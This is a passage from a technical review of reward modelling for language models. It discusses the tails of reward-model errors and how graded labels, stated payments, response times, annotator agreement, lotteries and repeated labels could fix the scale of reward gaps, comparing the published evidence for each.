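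Kwa and colleagues also examined real reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, with no sign of heavy tails. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. They infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too. Since independent light-tailed errors shouldn't cause over-optimisation, they suggest that the falls Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on quality.

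Even the finding that Starling's scores are light-tailed applies to the raw scores, which are log odds. If a developer converted them to Bradley-Terry strengths by exponentiating them, normally distributed scores would become log-normal, which is heavy-tailed, and the KL penalty would no longer limit how high the average reward could go.

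## Data that could fix the scale

Suppose labellers prefer an answer that corrects a spelling mistake 99% of the time, and prefer one that corrects dangerous medical advice just as often. Their choices can't show that the medical correction matters more. Developers might be able to measure the difference by asking people how much better an answer is, what they would pay for it or what risk they would take to get it. They could also time people's choices or put the same question to many people. Each method relies on a different assumption about how people behave.

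### Graded labels

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which annotators compared two responses and said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could declare both responses invalid, but they could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences. Three to five people judged most pairs. Agreement among their raw labels was 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

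One way to use the grades is to number them 1, 2 and 3 and put the number, $m$, into the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers tried two versions:

$$-\log\sigma(\text{gap}-m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -m\log\sigma(\text{gap}).$$

If 90 of 100 people choose A over B, the ordinary loss gives a gap of 2.2. The first version raises the gap to 3.1 if all 100 call their choice "slightly better" and to 5.1 if they all call it "much better". The second version leaves it at 2.2 in both cases, because multiplying every term by the same number doesn't move the minimum of the loss. It changes the gap only when people on opposite sides use different grades. In the earlier example, 70% of people slightly preferred a joking answer and 30% strongly preferred a plain one. Weights of 1 and 3 put the plain answer ahead by 0.25, but weights of 1 and 2 put the joking answer ahead by 0.15. The labels don't show whether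 "much better" should count as 2 or 3.

On RewardBench, a test of how often reward models pick the better response, the model trained with the second version scored 92.7%. The models trained with the first version and with the ordinary loss both scored 91.5%.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the spacing of the grades from the data. In their model, a labeller perceives the reward gap $g$ with some random error and picks a grade according to which thresholds the perceived gap exceeds. If grade $k$ begins at the threshold $\tau_k$, then

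$$P(\text{grade } k \text{ or higher})=\sigma(g-\tau_k).$$

This resembles the standard analysis of happiness surveys. The grades are ordinal, so the step from "slightly better" to "better" may not be the same size as the step from "better" to "much better". In one test, the researchers shifted every training label by one level. The model's RewardBench average stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels, because the thresholds adjusted to the shift.

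The thresholds do not fix the unit of reward by themselves. If a model grades every training example correctly, multiplying all its rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. The researchers therefore penalise large thresholds, and the strength of that penalty influences the unit. Their model made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and the average reward gap in those errors was 0.5 rather than 3.8. Some of the difference in the average gap may come from a smaller unit, although the number of errors doesn't depend on the unit. Dividing the average gap in each model's errors by that model's typical reward gap would make the error sizes comparable.

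On held-out pairs, the threshold model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best figures for models with thresholds fitted only after training were 16.1% and 48.7%. The threshold model's advantage at picking the better response was less consistent. Its best version had the highest average in seven of twelve comparisons across three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks.

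Grades can separate the spelling and medical examples when choice frequencies can't. Suppose 99% of people choose the better answer in both pairs, but only 5% call the corrected spelling "much better", while 95% say this of the corrected medical advice. No single amount of noise fits both pairs. If each pair has its own noise scale $q$, and "much better" begins at the same gap $\tau$ for both, the log odds of the two shares for a pair are

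$$L_1=\frac{g}{q},\qquad L_2=\frac{g-\tau}{q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{g}{\tau}=\frac{L_1}{L_1-L_2}.$$

This gives a gap of $0.61\tau$ for the spelling and $2.8\tau$ for the medical advice, so the medical improvement is 4.6 times as large. The calculation still uses the logistic curve, but it now requires that people use "much better" in the same way on every prompt, rather than that every pair is equally noisy. It fails if a labeller uses "much better" to mean much better than most spelling corrections.

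The instructions can also change what a grade means. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling, so under this rule the corrected spelling should get the highest grade. Such grades made training more efficient in their experiments, but they estimate how often people would prefer a response and don't measure how much the difference matters.

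Annotators can also grade single responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the levels good, normal and bad to tie scores to an absolute scale. If the levels mean the same thing on every prompt, they limit how much the zero point can vary between prompts. They don't show whether the step from bad to normal is a larger improvement than the step from normal to good.

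### Willingness to pay

Money provides a unit that people already use for very different things. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum report asking five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another. The dataset covers more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and the labellers said that naming a price took roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. Training then minimises

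$$\big(r(B)-r(A)-w\big)^2,$$

where $w$ is the stated payment for going from A to B. With enough accurate payments, this determines the gaps on every prompt in one common unit, which is the information missing from the noiseless choices in their impossibility theorem.

The method assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the person paying, which is itself a claim about marginal utility. This assumption introduces little error for small sums. If someone with $20,000 has logarithmic utility for money, giving up $5 reduces their utility by 5.0005 times as much as giving up $1. But if they would pay $10,000 to avoid a dangerous answer, that payment would reduce their utility by nearly 14,000 times as much as giving up $1, rather than 10,000 times.

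Differences between people are a larger problem, because a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by the standard deviation of that labeller's payments. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but also any real difference in how much the labellers care about the quality of answers.

The payments were also hypothetical, so people may have exaggerated them. This would change the ratios between gaps only if they exaggerated unevenly, for example more for health advice than for style. Collecting real money for some randomly chosen answers would check for this.

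The researchers compared a model trained on payments with one trained by ordinary DPO. The payment-trained model had a 56% lower mean squared error in predicting held-out payments. This suggests that payments contain information that choices lack, but mean squared error depends on the unit. A choice-trained model whose gaps were exactly twice the payments would have a large error despite getting every ratio right. Rescaling its gaps before the comparison, or reporting a correlation, would be fairer. The researchers also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic one. But that model describes the errors in judging a given pair and allows the true gaps across pairs to have any distribution.

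A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which whole model they preferred. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on payments favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO 33% of the time. This is the best evidence for training on payments, because the labellers judged whole models.

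In a simulation with a known reward, training on the exact reward gaps gave a 50% higher average reward than DPO. But the simulated labels contained no errors, so this result shows how much perfect information about the gaps helps, not how accurate stated payments are. Training on the real payments gave more modest results.

| Held-out test | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
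| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments made the model better on pairs that labellers cared about and worse on style, as one would expect if the payments reflect importance. Most of the differences were small, and both models scored close to chance on the first test.

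### Response times

People usually choose faster when the options are further apart. *Time will tell* cites evidence for this from comparisons of numbers, favourite colours and risky prospects. The usual explanation is that a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. In the version that Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use, the evidence drifts at a speed equal to the reward gap $g$, and the person chooses when it reaches $+a$ or $-a$. Then

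$$P(\text{better response})=\sigma(2ag),\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{a\tanh(ag)}{g}.$$

The table sets $a=1$ and uses arbitrary units of time.

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better response | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Once people almost always choose the better response, their choices provide little more information about the gap, but doubling the gap still roughly halves the time they take to choose. Response times can also help show whether someone chooses consistently because their preference is strong or because they are careful. Someone with a gap of 2 and $a=1$ and someone with a gap of 1 who waits for twice as much evidence ($a=2$) both choose the better response 98% of the time, but the first takes 0.48 units of time and the second takes 1.93.

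Researchers can use response times to tell which of two gaps is larger even when the pairs have different amounts of noise. Suppose the errors in judging a pair are symmetric around the true gap $g$, and people choose the worse response 25% of the time. They then perceive a gap below 0 in 25% of judgments and, by symmetry, a gap above $2g$ in another 25%. Because people judge larger perceived gaps faster, the judgments above $2g$ are the fastest third of the choices of the better response. The slowest time in that third, the cut-off time, is how long people take to judge a perceived gap of $2g$. If people choose the better response 90% of the time, the same reasoning applies to the fastest ninth. *Time will tell* proves that the pair with the shorter cut-off time has the larger true gap, provided that a perceived gap of a given size always takes the same time to judge. Researchers need many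 judgments of each pair but don't have to assume a logistic curve.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how response times can help recover the average preference of people who disagree. In the example of the joking answer, the minority with a gap of 5 would choose more than twice as fast as the majority with a gap of 1. Giving quick choices more weight can correct the average even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing. In simulations and in a dataset of choices between earlier and later rewards, the method approached the right average, while an estimate from choices alone remained biased.

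Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on preferences between images, where researchers can often treat the time before deliberation as constant. With text from language models, that time may depend on what people have to read. Even if researchers could subtract reading time perfectly, people might spot a spelling mistake in a second but need a minute to find an error in medical advice. The model would then assign the larger gap to the spelling mistake. Like choice frequencies, response times measure how easily people can tell two answers apart rather than how much better one of them is.

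### Ranking the strength of preferences

Kaufmann and colleagues designed *ResponseRank* for unreliable signals of this kind. It groups comparisons that should be similar, such as those from one annotator, and sorts each group by the signal. A choice that took 2 seconds ranks above a 4-second choice by the same person, but the method doesn't treat the faster choice as twice as strong. Training then encourages larger reward gaps for comparisons higher in the ranking.

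For two comparisons with predicted gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$, the first of which ranks higher, the method maximises

$$\frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1}+e^{g_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero and pushes both predicted gaps above zero. The expression is 0.49 with gaps of 2 and 1, and 0.22 with gaps of 1 and 2, so the model fits better when the stronger preference has the larger gap. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The signal only has to order comparisons correctly within a group, although the formula still influences the sizes of the fitted gaps.

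In simulations with artificial response times, *ResponseRank* matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% of the data. The researchers then tested real signals on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair of language-model responses.

| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 percentage points higher |
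| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Response time | No improvement |

Response times in MultiPref mostly reflected things other than preference strength. Within a typical annotator's data, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. Annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which probably obscured any relationship between response time and preference strength. A simpler interface that timed only the choice would be a better test.

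*ResponseRank* matched ordinary training's final score with about 30% fewer pairs when it used annotator agreement as the signal. But measuring agreement took four annotations per pair instead of one, so even with fewer pairs it needed about 2.8 times as many judgments. The method is useful to a developer who already has the extra annotations. A developer starting from nothing would need to know whether spending the same money on new pairs works better. Agreement is also a choice frequency, estimated here from four people, so it can't distinguish between the spelling and medical examples either.

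### Lotteries over responses

Suppose a tenant asks how to recover a deposit, and a reward model scores three answers 0, 2 and 4. Answer A gives an out-of-date deadline, B gives the correct one, and C gives the correct deadline and drafts a letter to the landlord. A labeller who imagines being the tenant could be asked: "Would you rather have B for certain, or a coin toss between A and C?" If the labeller maximises expected utility $u$ and chooses B, then

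$$u(B)>\tfrac12u(A)+\tfrac12u(C),\qquad\text{so}\qquad u(B)-u(A)>u(C)-u(B).$$

The two steps in reward are equal, so this answer would mean that utility has diminishing returns in reward over this range. Using answers with one, two and three worked examples would instead test whether each extra example adds less than the one before.

Varying the gamble's odds until the labeller is indifferent gives the ratio of the gaps, as the theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies. If this happens when the gamble gives C with probability $p$, the lower gap is $p/(1-p)$ times the upper. The curves developers have proposed for reward shaping all fit the same pairwise choices but predict quite different values of $p$.

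| If value follows | Break-even chance of getting C |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 50% |
| Log-sigmoid, with B as the reference | 72% |
| Inada-inspired curve, with its threshold at B | 78% |
| Sigmoid, with C as the reference | 21% |
| Bradley-Terry strength | 12% |

Lotteries can also compare responses to different prompts. Suppose someone is indifferent between a guaranteed spelling mistake and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dangerous medical advice. Under expected utility, the medical error is 1,000 times as bad as the spelling mistake, a ratio far too large to estimate from choice frequencies.

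Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that ordinary decisions made under uncertainty can provide similar information. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is having a heart attack, but treats whenever the chance is at least 20%, reveals that they consider missing a heart attack four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. If the doctor knew the diagnosis, they would make the right decision however bad each mistake was, so their choice wouldn't reveal this ratio. Developers might therefore learn from how people act on answers that may be wrong, without asking about artificial coin tosses.

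Attitudes to risk complicate all of these inferences. In prospect theory, a typical person feels a loss 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose such a person values the two steps equally, treats B as what they already have and takes the odds at face value. They will want a 69% chance of C before they gamble, which is close to the log-sigmoid's 72%. People also tend to give small chances too much weight. Under the weighting curve and typical values used in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss counts as about 2.2%. Someone who is indifferent between that chance of dangerous advice and a certain spelling mistake would then consider the advice only about 44 times as bad as the mistake.

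Tung and colleagues simulated people choosing between the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. They compared a method that learns rewards by assuming people maximise expected utility with one that also estimates their attitudes to risk. Estimating attitudes to risk led to better decisions when the simulated people followed prospect theory, but worse ones when they maximised expected utility. It therefore helps only if real people depart from expected utility, and the experiment did not measure how far they do because it had no human participants.

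Carefully chosen gambles can remove the effect of how people weigh chances. Let D and E be two answers to another question, both worse than A, with E better than D. The first choice is between an even chance of B or D and an even chance of A or E. The second is between an even chance of C or D and an even chance of B or E. If someone accepts D in place of E to turn A into B, but not to turn B into C, then the gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between B and C. This holds however the person weighs the outcomes of a coin toss, as long as the weights are the same in both choices.

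This still measures utility for gambles, which may differ from strength of preference when nothing is uncertain. Utility for gambles may be more relevant to choosing a language model. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) treats a text generator as a lottery over its possible outputs, and a user who asks one question faces that lottery. A developer serving a million users may instead care about the total benefit, without adjusting further for each user's dislike of risk.

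No published trial appears to ask people to choose between lotteries over language-model responses. Whitfill and Slocum leave lottery questions to future work. Their labellers' choices between whole models come closest. A model that is better on one prompt and worse on another is a gamble for someone who doesn't know which prompt will come up.

### Repeated labels

Asking many people about the same pair measures its choice frequency directly, without relying on a network to generalise from similar pairs. A handful of labels is not enough. If people choose the better response 90% of the time, four labellers will all agree on it 66% of the time, which would suggest an infinite reward gap. With $n$ independent labels and a choice frequency $p$, the standard error of the estimated Bradley-Terry gap is roughly

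$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

| Choice frequency | Reward gap | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 533 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 10,101 |

Collecting repeated labels on every pair in a dataset would be too expensive, but a developer could do it for a few prompts with several responses each and use those labels to test the link function and the assumption of constant noise. The rest of the budget could go to single labels on new pairs, which would train the reward model on more kinds of response.

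Developers who collect a few labels per pair often use them to remove disagreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* kept the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where those labels still differed widely, and excluded the 22% whose average label rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878. This filtering probably makes the direction of each remaining preference more reliable, but it discards pairs whose evenly split labels show that the reward gap is small.

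Kaufmann and colleagues also tried using agreement as the target probability in the Bradley-Terry loss, so that split labels would produce a smaller reward gap than unanimous ones. This raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using only the order of the agreement scores had raised it by 3.0 points. With four labels per pair, the order seems more useful than the exact frequencies.

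The table compares the kinds of data.

| Data | What they can identify | Main assumption | Evidence on language-model responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded labels | Which gaps are larger, if they get different grades; relative sizes if the shape of the errors is known | A grade means the same on every prompt and to every person | Afsharrad and colleagues predicted grades better, with mixed gains in picking the better response |
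| Willingness to pay | Relative sizes of gaps, including between prompts | Each dollar is worth the same, and people would pay what they say | Whitfill and Slocum favoured the preferred model in 90% of cases, against 83% for DPO |
| Response times | Which gaps are larger; relative sizes under a model of how people decide | Larger gaps lead to faster choices, after allowing for reading time | Kaufmann and colleagues found no improvement |
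| Agreement between annotators | Which pairs have higher choice frequencies | People agree more when the gap is larger | A gain of 3.0 points, using four annotations per pair |
| Lotteries | Relative sizes of gaps, including between prompts | People maximise expected utility, or their attitude to risk is known | No published trial found |
| Repeated labels | The choice frequency of each pair, and its gap if the link function is known | Noise is the same for every pair | Agreement as a target probability gave no significant gain |
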